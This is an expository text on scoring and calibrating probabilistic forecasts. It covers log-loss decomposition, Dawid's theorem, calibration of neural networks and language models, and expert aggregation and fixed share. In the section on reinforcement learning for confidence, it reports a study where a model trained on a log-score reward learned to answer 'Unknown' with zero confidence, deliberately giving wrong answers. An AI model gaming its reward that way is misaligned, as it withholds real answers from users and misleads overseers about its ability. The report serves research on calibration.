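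| Forecast | Rainy days | Frequency | Refinement | Calibration error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 of 50 | 0.7 | 30.54 | 7.68 | 38.23 |
| 0.2 | 10 of 50 | 0.2 | 25.02 | 0 | 25.02 |
| Both | 45 of 100 | 0.45 | 55.56 | 7.68 | 63.25 |

Her neighbour announces 0.45 every evening. It rained on 45 of the 100 days, so the neighbour is perfectly calibrated, but her loss is 68.81 nats, all of it refinement. The first forecaster is overconfident, yet her loss is 5.57 nats lower. Sorting the days into a wetter and a drier group made her refinement 13.25 nats lower than her neighbour's, and her overconfidence added only 7.68 nats of calibration error.

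Better calibration therefore lowers log loss only if informativeness stays the same. If the first forecaster had announced 0.7 instead of 0.9, her loss would have been 55.56. Copying her neighbour would have made her calibrated but raised her loss. Chen and colleagues add that calibration does not prove expertise, since randomised procedures can achieve it without any knowledge of how the outcomes arise.

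The split between the two terms also depends on how often the forecaster repeats a forecast. If she had never used the same number twice, announcing 0.9001, 0.9002 and so on, every group would contain a single day. The frequency in each group would be 0 or 1, the refinement would be zero, and the whole loss of about 63 nats would count as calibration error. People who measure calibration therefore usually round forecasts or group similar ones, and the result depends on how coarsely they do this.

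Even a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will usually have some calibration error, because the observed frequencies vary by chance. In large groups, this error averages about half a nat for each distinct probability she uses. One group in the example contributed 7.68 nats, far more than this average. If the true probability of rain had been 0.9 on all 50 days, the probability of 35 or fewer rainy days would have been about 7 in 100,000.

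### Belief beforehand, frequency afterwards

Propriety is a property of a scoring rule, whereas calibration is a property of a record of forecasts and outcomes. They are easy to confuse because both compare an announced probability with a better one. Propriety concerns the loss a forecaster expects before the outcome, calculated from her own beliefs, however foolish. Anyone with the record can check calibration without knowing what she believed. The forecaster in the example may have reported her beliefs honestly and still been miscalibrated. Her neighbour may have known more about the next day's weather than she let on, in which case her forecasts were dishonest even if they were calibrated.

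The two notions come apart further if an employer pays for calibration alone. Suppose a forecaster has announced 0.5 on nine days, four of them rainy, and believes that it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.9. These are her expected totals over the ten days, in nats:

| She announces | Refinement | Calibration error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.18 | 0.38 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 6.91 | 0.02 | 6.93 |

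Announcing 0.5 will probably bring that group to exactly five rainy days in ten, so it almost eliminates her expected calibration error. But it also withholds nearly everything she knows about tomorrow. So calibration error alone is not a proper score, although it is one of two terms whose sum is strictly proper.

### Dawid's theorem

Belief and frequency are connected in one way, through the forecaster's opinion of her own future record. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory. She starts with one joint distribution over everything she might observe. Each evening she conditions it on everything she has seen, including how her earlier forecasts turned out, and announces the resulting probability of rain.

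Someone then picks a set of test days. Almost any rule for picking them will do, as long as it settles whether a day is included before that day's weather is known. Dawid proves that the forecaster gives probability one to the claim that, if the set of test days grows without limit, the difference between the frequency of rain on those days and her average forecast for them tends to zero. If the rule picks the days on which her forecast was close to 0.3, she is certain that it will rain on about 30% of them in the long run. She is equally certain that the long-run frequency of rain on Mondays, or on days that follow rain, will match her average forecast for those days.

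The proof treats her forecasting errors as winnings in a fair game. On each test day, take the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) minus her forecast. By her own beliefs the evening before, this error is zero on average. Divide the first error by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and add them up. A single error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum never exceeds

(1/4) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24,

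or about 0.41. By the martingale convergence theorem, the running total in a fair game with bounded variance settles down to a finite limit with probability one. Kronecker's lemma, a result about series, then shows that the plain average of the errors tends to zero.

However, the probability one in the theorem is the forecaster's own, and nothing in the proof connects it to the actual weather. Joseph Kadane made this point in a comment printed with Dawid's paper. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent and certain of her calibration, but she will be proved wrong within days.

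Dawid describes one case in which the forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated is justified. Suppose that the weather follows some distribution in a family, that observations can identify which one, and that her prior leaves none of the family out. Under weak conditions, her forecasts then approach the true probabilities, so she will be calibrated. If the family is wrong, she may still pass a crude test. For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days after a wet day. A forecaster who treats the days as tosses of one coin with an unknown bias will eventually forecast about 0.5 every evening. She is calibrated overall but fails a test restricted to days after rain.

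Dawid thought the theorem did more to undermine coherence than to support Bayesians. Suppose that the actual temperature has exceeded the forecaster's median on 80% of a long run of days. Her next median already takes that record into account, so if she is coherent she must still think the temperature equally likely to fall above or below it. If she shifted her forecasts because the record looked bad, she would be abandoning the distribution she started with. She gives probability zero to being miscalibrated forever, although this plainly happens to people. Dawid wanted rational forecasters to give every serious possibility some positive probability, and he wrote that his confidence in "the universal applicability of the theory of coherence" was shaken. He recommended that forecasters test their own probabilities as they would test a statistical system, and revise them when they fail, even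 though doing so is incoherent.

Kadane was less troubled. He argued that nobody could write down a distribution over all future evidence, including weather theories not yet invented, and that no finite record contradicts a claim about a limit. His second point is correct, but it also means the theorem cannot help a forecaster decide when to worry about a bad record. *The calibration question* leaves this to judgment. A forecaster may attribute part of a bad record to luck, but she must weigh that explanation against the possibility that she knew too little.

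### Seidenfeld's case against calibration as a goal

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argues that calibration is a poor standard for choosing between forecasters. He considers it useless over the long run with feedback after every round, because every coherent forecaster is almost sure that she will be calibrated. The prospect of calibration therefore gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

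Seidenfeld considers calibration harmful over the short run, because a forecaster who wants a good calibration score has a reason to hedge. Like the forecaster who announced 0.5 while believing 0.9, she can ignore what she knows about tomorrow and announce the more predictable frequency of some larger class of days. He also warns against using surveys with related questions to correct people's probabilities. If a forecaster gives 0.9 to rain in each of 50 neighbouring villages and the day stays dry, her one mistake appears in the record as 50 failures.

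His argument about hedging counts against paying forecasters for calibration, but not against measuring their calibration error after they have forecast under log loss. The decomposition can then show whether a large loss came from a lack of information or from exaggeration. His long-run argument is weaker when the user already has the records. Even if two coherent forecasters were both sure in advance that they would be calibrated, the records can show the user that only one of them was.

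### When training on log loss produces calibration

Developers train a statistical model by adjusting its parameters to make its average log loss on a set of examples as low as they can. The true probabilities minimise expected log loss and are calibrated, but a real model can represent only some of the possible rules for assigning probabilities, and usually none of them gives the true ones. Many practitioners still expect a model trained this way to be calibrated because the true probabilities minimise expected log loss. The user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, gives this reason for saying that logistic regression is well calibrated by default.

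*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where minimizing log loss does not produce calibrated forecasts. Half of the examples are negative, with a measurement x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, from −1 to 1, half of the examples are positive. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives a probability of about 0.75 at x = 0.75, where the frequency is 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

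They also prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs would lower its expected loss. This is the grouping identity with expectations in place of counts, since calibration error is the most that such a function could reduce the loss. A model can meet this condition even if its loss is far from the lowest possible. Logistic regression fails it in the counterexample because changing the prediction 0.75 to 0.5 would lower the expected loss, and the S-shaped curve cannot incorporate that change.

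A neural network can't apply every conceivable correction either, so Błasiok and colleagues prove a version for simple ones. They write each output p as log-odds, t = ln( p/(1 − p) ), and allow corrections that shift t by at most 4, where the shift changes no faster than t itself. Let G be the largest expected saving in log loss from any such correction. They measure miscalibration by E, the largest average value of (outcome − p) × w(t) over all weighting functions w that stay between −1 and 1 and have a slope of at most 1/4. Then

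2E² ≤ G ≤ 4E.

If no simple correction saves more than 0.0002 nats per example, for instance, E is at most 0.01. One informal explanation for why many modern networks are well calibrated is that a simple correction amounts to a few extra layers, so a large network trained for long enough has probably found it already.

The condition has to hold on new data, where image classifiers from around 2017 failed to meet it. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues compared a small network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer one, both trained on log loss to sort small photographs into 100 categories. The older network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate but heavily overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and frequency after grouping similar confidences, was 16.5 percentage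 points. ECE is measured in units of probability, whereas the calibration error in log loss is measured in nats. The forecaster who announced 0.9 and 0.2 would have an ECE of 10 points.

Guo and colleagues then divided the large network's raw scores by a single number, chosen to minimise log loss on photographs that it had not trained on. This reduced its ECE to 1.3 points without changing which category it ranked first. One of the simplest possible corrections could thus still improve the trained network. Błasiok and colleagues attribute this to training sets small enough for the networks to fit almost perfectly without achieving a low loss on new photographs. Current models train on so much data that their losses on training data and new data are nearly equal.

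### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Large language models provide a test of this account because they are trained in two stages. A base model first learns to predict the next token under log loss. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. If the account is right, the base model should be well calibrated, and further training may make its calibration worse.

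In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question and used a program to group answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the most common answer's share of the 50 as the model's confidence and checked how often that answer was right. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions.

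Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and the smallest were about as well calibrated as the largest. Many of the models with further training were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model isolates the effect of the loss. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained on log loss. They were better calibrated than the third version, which had additional training on human preferences and was significantly miscalibrated.

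Calibration also broke down in base models that reasoned step by step through the mathematics problems before answering. These models were underconfident. On easier problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was much less than 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted poor calibration in this setting. To correct its confidence in an answer, a model must adjust its very first tokens, which requires information about the answer it will reach. That information isn't available before the model has worked through the problem. In a further test on five base models, those that could more easily learn to predict their own final answers from the question alone were also better calibrated.

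*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on human feedback harms calibration even when accuracy improves, and attributes the harm partly to how developers test models. Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses confidently scores at least as well as one that answers "I don't know".

### Using the logarithmic score as the reward

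If rewards that ignore confidence damage calibration, a logarithmic reward might repair it. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer trivia questions and then state its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the stated confidence gave to the actual outcome, right or wrong, with a cap to avoid infinite penalties. They treated the answers as fixed, so training could change only the confidence. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

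Training also made the stated confidence more informative. A right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one in 59% of comparisons before training and 86% after, counting ties as half. A rival method, which trained a separate classifier on the model's internal activity, would rank first on ECE alone, with a slightly lower value of 0.019, but it reached only 82% in these comparisons.

The improvement carried over only partly to other models and subjects. For two Qwen models and a Gemma model, ECE fell from between 0.32 and 0.53 to between 0.09 and 0.15. Training the Llama model on trivia lowered its ECE on medical exam questions from 0.448 to 0.115, but raised it slightly on common-sense questions, from 0.282 to 0.293. Calibration is relative to a set of questions, so training on one set does not guarantee calibration on another.

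A proper reward can also fail because of the training algorithm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to forecast whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. ECE was at most 0.04 with two common algorithms, PPO and RLOO, but 0.29 with a third, GRPO, although the reward was the same and accuracy hardly differed. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every forecast to one end or the other of the permitted range, 0.01 or 0.99.

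The cause was a step that rescales the rewards. GRPO samples several forecasts for the same question, subtracts the average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the sampled forecasts lie close to it. Raising a forecast by 0.01 gains 0.014 nats if the event happens and loses 0.033 if it doesn't. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, the gain and the loss cancel, so log loss alone wouldn't move the forecast. But the rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen, by the same ratio of 0.033 to 0.014. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the gain and the loss equally large, and since the gain occurs more often, training pushes the forecast upwards. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, ECE fell to 0.036.

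The most serious failure occurs when a model learns its answers and its confidence together. A weather forecaster can't make the weather easier to predict, but a model can make its own correctness predictable by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on one set of questions, some of which lacked the documents needed to answer them, depended on the reward as follows:

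| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer, confidence ignored | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Log score only | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus log score | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 20.9% |

When trained on the log score alone, the model learned to give useless answers, such as "Unknown", with zero confidence. If the event to forecast is "this answer is correct", it never happens, so these forecasts have no calibration error and the best possible refinement. Both terms of the decomposition are calculated with the outcomes taken as given, so neither measures the model's role in causing them.

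Adding a bonus of 1 for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly only on questions that the model is likely to get right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* had shown in theory that such a reward can favour a wrong answer, and Tan and colleagues calculate that it does so whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. This fits the results, in which accuracy fell by a larger proportion on the hard questions. Reducing the weight of the log score to 0.19 lowers that threshold almost to zero, and in the experiment accuracy returned to its original level.

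## Competing with a finite list of forecasters

Suppose a forecaster sees the forecasts of N experts each day before announcing her own, and wants her regret against them to be small. She can announce a weighted average of their forecasts. With the right weights, her regret is at most ln N on every sequence. Copying the expert with the lowest total loss so far is riskier, because that expert may give the next outcome a probability of zero. The average gives the outcome a positive probability as long as at least one expert with positive weight does.

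### The Bayesian mixture

The forecaster starts by giving each expert i a prior weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to one. If she has no reason to favour any expert, each weight is 1/N. Every evening she announces the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. After seeing the weather, she multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one again. This is Bayes' rule with the experts as hypotheses, although none of them has to be true. Kalnishkan (2009), in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Laissez-Faire Investment*, derives the same rule by giving each expert a share of a sum of money and letting it invest whatever it has earned.

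Suppose that expert A always gives rain a probability of 0.8, expert B always gives it 0.4, and the three days turn out wet, wet and dry. With equal prior weights, the mixture forecasts as follows:

| Day | Weight of A | Weight of B | Forecast of rain | Outcome | Probability given to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | rain | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | rain | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.72 | dry | 0.28 |

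The mixture's joint probability is 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.28 = 0.112. Expert A gave the sequence probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and expert B gave it 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. The mixture's probability is exactly the average of these two.

This always happens. Before rescaling, expert i's weight after t days is wᵢ times the joint probability fᵢ that the expert gave to the first t outcomes. Call the sum of these unscaled weights Wₜ, so W₀ = 1. The probability that the mixture gives to the outcome on day t is Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁. When we multiply these ratios over n days, everything cancels except Wₙ:

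p(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ) ≥ wᵢ fᵢ(y₁, …, yₙ)

The inequality holds for every expert i because no term in the sum is negative. Taking negative logarithms gives

mixture's total loss ≤ expert i's total loss + ln(1/wᵢ).

With equal prior weights, the last term is ln N. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit this result to De Santis, Markowski and Wegman's 1988 work. In the example, the regret is ln(0.128/0.112) = 0.134 nats, below the limit of ln 2 = 0.693.

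By the same algebra, the regret against any expert is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of its final weight to its prior weight. Expert A ends with a weight of 0.571, so the regret against it is ln(0.571/0.5), which is again 0.134. Regret therefore reaches ln N only if one expert ends up with all the weight.

The bound requires no assumption about the weather, and the forecaster doesn't have to know how long the game will last or how the experts make their forecasts. The bound also grows slowly with the number of experts, from 6.9 nats for a thousand to 13.8 for a million. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) uses this slow growth to replace an infinite class of density curves with a finite list. The logarithm of the list's length grows only like √(n ln n), so the regret per round still tends to zero.

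The experts can themselves be learning methods. In *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, Jun and Ohn (2026) run several regression models with different assumptions about how smooth a curve is. Each model learns from the data as they arrive, and the total log loss of a mixture of their forecasts exceeds that of the best model by at most the logarithm of the number of models.

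### Lists for which ln N is the best possible

Suppose N experts are each certain of a different weather sequence. The forecaster's probabilities for these sequences sum to at most one, so she gives at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less. If that sequence occurs, the expert who predicted it has zero loss and she has a loss of at least ln N. Therefore no forecaster can guarantee a regret below ln N against these experts, and the equal-weight mixture achieves exactly ln N.

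When the experts resemble each other, a better guarantee may exist, but the equal-weight mixture may not achieve it. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider two experts forecasting rain over n days, one who always gives it a probability of 1/2 and another who always gives it 1/2 + 1/(2n). The minimax regret is at most 10/√n nats, or 0.01 nats over a million days. But if every day is dry, the first expert gives the sequence about e times the probability that the second does. The mixture then ends with a weight of 0.73 on the first expert, and its regret is ln(0.73/0.5), or 0.38 nats.

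Other prior weights do not help, because they raise the regret either when every day is dry or when every day is wet. The example shows that averaging the experts is not always the minimax strategy, even with two experts. This matters more for the theory than for a working forecaster, because a regret of 0.38 nats over a million days is harmless.

### Unequal weights and infinite lists

A forecaster who trusts one expert more than the others can give it a larger prior weight. If she gives a weather model a weight of 0.9 and divides the rest equally between two other experts, her regret is at most 0.105 nats against the model and 3.0 nats against either of the others. Because the weights sum to one, lowering one of these bounds raises at least one other.

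The proof also covers an infinite list of experts, as long as the weights have a finite sum. For example, the weights 1/(i(i + 1)) sum to one. The regret against expert i is then at most ln(i(i + 1)), which is 13.8 nats for the thousandth expert. Each expert's bound stays constant over time, but the bounds grow without limit down the list, so the order of the list matters. One natural order puts simple rules first. In coding terms, log₂(1/wᵢ) is the number of bits needed to name expert i, and the bound adds this to the length of the weather record compressed with that expert's forecasts.

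With a continuum of experts, such as all constant forecasts between 0% and 100%, a single expert usually has a weight of zero and the inequality gives no useful bound. The proof then has to use the combined weight of many neighbouring experts.

### Why the bound does not grow with time

On each day, the mixture's log loss is exactly ln Wₜ₋₁ − ln Wₜ. When an expert with a large weight causes the forecaster a large loss, that expert's weight falls by a corresponding amount, and so does W. Her daily losses add up to exactly −ln Wₙ, with no daily error term to accumulate, and Wₙ is at least the best expert's own unscaled weight.

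Many losses lack this property, including absolute loss, which is 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't. Cesa-Bianchi et al. used absolute loss in their 1997 paper *How to Use Expert Advice*. They justify it by imagining that the forecaster must say either "rain" or "dry" and says "rain" with probability p, so that the loss is her chance of being wrong.

Suppose that each day is wet with probability 1/2, and that one expert always says 0.6 and the other 0.4. Under absolute loss, every forecast has an expected loss of exactly 1/2, so the experts' wrong probabilities don't increase their expected loss. Whichever expert leaned towards the more frequent outcome benefits from the surplus of wet or dry days. The typical surplus after n days grows like √n, so the better expert's total loss is on average lower than any forecaster's by about 8 after 10,000 days and by about 80 after a million.

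Under log loss, the same two experts each lose an average of 0.0204 nats a day more than a constant forecast of 0.5. Over 10,000 days, this adds up to 204 nats, and the better expert recovers only about 16 of them through luck. Experts closer to 0.5 would lose less by being wrong but also gain less from luck. However close to 0.5 they are, the better of the two beats the constant forecast by at most about a third of a nat in total, on average.

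### Mixability and the aggregating algorithm

In 1990 Vladimir Vovk found a condition that tells us which losses allow a bound like ln N. Write ℓ(p, y) for the loss of forecast p when the outcome is y. The idea is to treat e^(−ηℓ) as if it were the probability given to the outcome, where the learning rate η sets how strongly a loss reduces an expert's weight. A loss is mixable with learning rate η if, for all forecasts p₁, …, p_N and all weights v₁, …, v_N that sum to one, there is a single forecast p with

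ℓ(p, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ vᵢ e^(−ηℓ(pᵢ, y)) for every outcome y.

Vovk's aggregating algorithm outputs such a p every evening and then multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ). By the same cancellation as before, its regret against expert i is at most (1/η) ln(1/wᵢ), or (ln N)/η if all experts start with equal weights.

For log loss with η = 1, e^(−ℓ) is the probability the expert gave to the outcome. The right-hand side is then the log loss of the weighted average forecast. Announcing that average therefore satisfies the condition with equality, and the aggregating algorithm is the Bayesian mixture.

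The condition can fail when two equally weighted experts are certain of opposite outcomes. Any forecast then has a log loss of at least ln 2 on one of the outcomes, but the condition requires a loss of at most (ln 2)/η on both, so it fails for every learning rate η above 1. Under absolute loss, any forecast has a loss of at least 1/2 on one of the outcomes, but the condition requires at most (1/η) ln( 2/(1 + e^(−η)) ), which is below 1/2 for every positive η. Absolute loss is therefore not mixable at any learning rate.

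For absolute loss, Kalnishkan gives a weaker bound in which the best expert's loss is multiplied by a factor of about 1 + η/4 for small η, and (ln N)/η is added to it. A low learning rate keeps the factor close to 1 but makes the added term large. If the best expert loses n/2, the best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/n), which gives a regret of about √(n ln N/2). The table compares the guarantees for two outcomes, with the Brier score as the squared error (p − y)²:

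| Loss | Highest learning rate | Regret guarantee | N = 100, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1 | ln N | 4.6 |
| Spherical | 1.41 | 0.71 ln N | 3.3 |
| Brier | 2 | 0.5 ln N | 2.3 |
| Absolute | none | √(n ln N/2) | 152 |

Each loss has its own scale, so the smaller numbers for the Brier and spherical scores don't make those losses better. Only the guarantee for absolute loss depends on n. In *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998) prove that this difference is unavoidable. For a wide range of losses, the minimax regret over lists of N experts is either proportional to ln N or at least of order √(n ln N). They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the constant in front of ln N when N and n are large.

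### Vovk's case for log loss

The Brier score is also mixable, so mixability alone does not distinguish log loss. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, argues that log loss is the most selective of the proper mixable losses. A forecaster who is close to optimal under log loss is close to optimal under all the others, but the reverse is not true.

His proof turns any improvement under another loss into an improvement under log loss. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 and a rival gives it 0.9. A third forecaster can combine their forecasts into 0.82. If it rains, the rival's Brier loss is 0.24 lower than the first forecaster's, and the third forecaster's log loss is 0.49 nats lower than the first's, more than twice the Brier difference. If it stays dry, the rival's Brier loss is 0.56 higher than the first forecaster's, and the third forecaster's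 log loss is 1.02 nats higher, less than twice the Brier difference.

Vovk shows that such a combination always exists, with the Brier score multiplied by its learning rate, 2. If a rival finishes 10 points ahead of the forecaster under the Brier score, someone could have beaten her by at least 20 nats under log loss. So if nobody can beat her by much under log loss, the same is true under the Brier score. Vovk makes "nobody" precise by comparing her with an ideal strategy that may take infinitely long to compute. Her forecasts are optimal for an infinite sequence if her loss never exceeds the ideal strategy's by more than some fixed amount.

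The reverse fails, for example, in a desert where it never rains. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of (t + 1)^(−3/4) on day t, so that her forecasts fall slowly towards zero. Her total Brier loss never exceeds 1.62, but her total log loss grows without limit, reaching about 37 nats after 10,000 days and 123 after a million. She stays within a constant of a perfect forecaster under Brier loss, but she becomes confident too slowly to do so under log loss.

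The cause is the curvature of each rule's entropy, which determines the penalty for a small error. For two outcomes, the ratio of the Brier score's curvature to that of log loss is 2p(1 − p). This ratio never exceeds 1/2, which is why the Brier score is mixable with a learning rate of 2. But the ratio falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson (2023), in *The Geometry of Mixability*, extend the comparison to any number of outcomes. They plot each forecast as a point whose coordinates are its losses under the possible outcomes. A loss's region contains every point that is no better than some forecast under any outcome. A smooth proper loss is mixable with learning rate η exactly when its region, enlarged by a factor of η, can slide around inside the region for log loss and touch every point of that region's boundary without crossing it.

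Vovk's argument has two limits that matter in practice. First, he shows that if forecasts must stay between some ε and 1 − ε, all smooth losses of this kind agree on which forecasters are optimal, so log loss is more selective only for forecasts close to certainty. Second, he compares the forecaster with every computable rival, so his argument does not imply that low regret against a short list carries over from log loss to the Brier score.

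For example, suppose it rains on 1% of days, and one expert always forecasts 0% and the other 50%. The first rainy day reduces the first expert's weight to zero, and from then on the mixture's forecast is 50%. Over 10,000 days, the mixture's total Brier loss is about 2,500, while the first expert's is about 100.

A more elaborate algorithm can avoid this. Chernov and Vovk showed in 2009 that one algorithm can keep its regret against every expert to order ln N, even if a different mixable proper loss applies to each expert, as recounted in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Abernethy and colleagues, 2026). In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) construct a forecaster whose regret is of order ln N under both log loss and the Brier score.

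They also show that the guarantee weakens if the user may choose any mixable proper loss. The best possible regret then grows like n^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, even against two simple experts whose forecasts vary with side information. If the user may choose any bounded proper loss, there are two experts against whom every forecaster's regret can be at least n/12.

### When the best expert changes

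Matching the best single expert may achieve little if different experts are good at different times. Suppose one expert always gives a 0.9 probability of a wet day and the other always gives 0.1, and 50 wet days are followed by 50 dry ones. Each expert loses 120.4 nats, and so does the equal-weight mixture. The mixture has zero regret, but a forecaster who said 50% every evening would have lost only 69.3 nats. By the end of the wet spell, the second expert's weight has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, and it takes the whole dry spell to return to one half. A forecaster who followed the first expert for the 50 wet days and then switched to the second would have lost only 10.5 nats.

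In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) adapt the mixture to compete with such switching. One way to derive their rule is to treat every sequence of experts as an expert in its own right. "Follow the first for 50 days and then the second" is one of the Nⁿ possible sequences. To choose prior weights, imagine that someone picks the first day's expert at random and then, each night, stays with the current expert with probability 1 − α or moves to one of the other N − 1 with probability α, choosing among them equally. A sequence with k switches then has the prior weight

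(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))ᵏ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ.

Nobody could update Nⁿ weights separately, but the forecaster doesn't need to. For tomorrow's forecast, she only needs the total weight of the sequences that follow each expert tomorrow. After seeing the weather, she multiplies and rescales the N totals as before. If this leaves an expert with weight v, a fraction 1 − α of that weight stays, and the expert receives an equal share of what the others give up:

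new weight = (1 − α)v + α(1 − v)/(N − 1)

This is the fixed-share update. It guarantees every expert a minimum weight of α/(N − 1), so no expert's weight becomes too small to recover. With α = 0.01 in the example, the second expert's weight is 1.1% at the end of the wet spell and rises to 10%, 50% and 89% after one, two and three dry days.

Since fixed share is a Bayesian mixture over sequences, its regret against any sequence with k switches is at most the logarithm of one over that sequence's prior weight:

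ln N + k ln(N − 1) + k ln(1/α) + (n − 1 − k) ln( 1/(1 − α) )

For the 100 days with one switch, this is 6.3 nats, so the forecaster's total loss is at most 16.8. The last term is the price of allowing for switches on nights when none happens. If she knows the number of switches in advance, setting α = k/(n − 1) limits the cost of each switch to

ln(N − 1) + ln( (n − 1)/k ) + 1

nats, on top of the initial ln N. The first term covers which expert comes next, and the other two cover when the change happens. With 10 experts and 9 switches in 10,000 days, each switch costs 10.2 nats and the total is about 94. A switch is thus worthwhile only if the new expert saves more than about 10 nats before the next one, which even a modest advantage achieves over a thousand days.

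She rarely knows how many switches to expect. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* gives a method that tunes α automatically. The additional loss is the same as for estimating the bias of a coin, but the method needs memory proportional to the number of experts times the number of rounds.

A simpler option is to let the switching rate fall as the game goes on. Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) show in *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* that if the switching rate on day t is (N − 1)/(Nt), the regret over any stretch of days ending on day t, against the best expert for that stretch, is at most ln N + ln t. With 10 experts and a stretch ending on day 10,000, this is 11.5 nats. They also prove that fixed share is optimal in the sense that, for every algorithm, some choice of switching rates gives fixed share a worst-case regret no higher than that algorithm's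 on every stretch.

### When every expert is wrong

None of these bounds keeps the forecaster's loss low if every expert on the list is bad. Suppose the two experts again always say 0.9 and 0.1, but each day is wet with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Over 1,000 days, the better expert loses about 1,176 nats on average, and the mixture loses at most 0.7 more. Saying 50% every evening gives a loss of 693 nats. If the forecaster adds "always 50%" to the list, her loss is at most 693 + ln 3, or about 694 nats. Adding a cautious expert can therefore increase her loss only slightly, but it protects her only against failures that she thought of beforehand.

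In this example, an equal blend of the two bad experts would always have given a probability of 50%. The Bayesian mixture starts with that blend, but its weights soon shift towards whichever expert is ahead. The bound compares the mixture with each expert separately, not with the best fixed blend of them. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) uses the best fixed blend as its benchmark, because often no single expert predicts well throughout and one poor forecast can add a large log loss.

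The weights are also unreliable evidence that an expert is correct. After 1,000 days, the surplus of wet or dry days is typically about 25. Each surplus day multiplies the odds between the two experts by 9, so one expert's weight is typically about 10²⁴ times the other's, even though both are equally wrong. The larger weight switches to the other expert whenever the surplus changes sign.

The weights are easier to interpret if one expert does announce the true probabilities. The forecaster's expected regret against that expert is the sum of the daily expected KL divergences between the true probabilities and her forecasts. With equal prior weights, this sum is at most ln N over the whole game, so on average her forecasts are close to the true probabilities on all but a limited number of days. Even then, the weights don't distinguish the true expert from another who makes the same forecasts.

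When the chance of rain is the same every day and each expert's forecast is constant but wrong, the weight eventually concentrates on the expert whose forecast has the smallest KL divergence from the truth, provided there is no tie. That expert is the best on the list under log loss but may be a poor choice under the Brier score, as in the example of the desert with 1% rain.

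## Competing with the best fixed probability

A forecaster can keep her regret against N experts to ln N, but that bound gives no guarantee against an infinite class, such as all the constant forecasts from 0% to 100%. She can still keep her regret against the best constant forecast to about (1/2) ln n over n outcomes. We can calculate the minimax regret for this class exactly, and the calculation shows what determines it for many richer classes.

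If it rains on m of n days, an expert who always forecasts rain with probability θ gives the sequence a probability of θᵐ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. This is largest at θ = m/n, so the best constant forecast is the observed frequency of rain, and its total loss is nH(m/n). With 30 rainy days in 100, for example, its loss is 61.1 nats.

### Copying the past frequency

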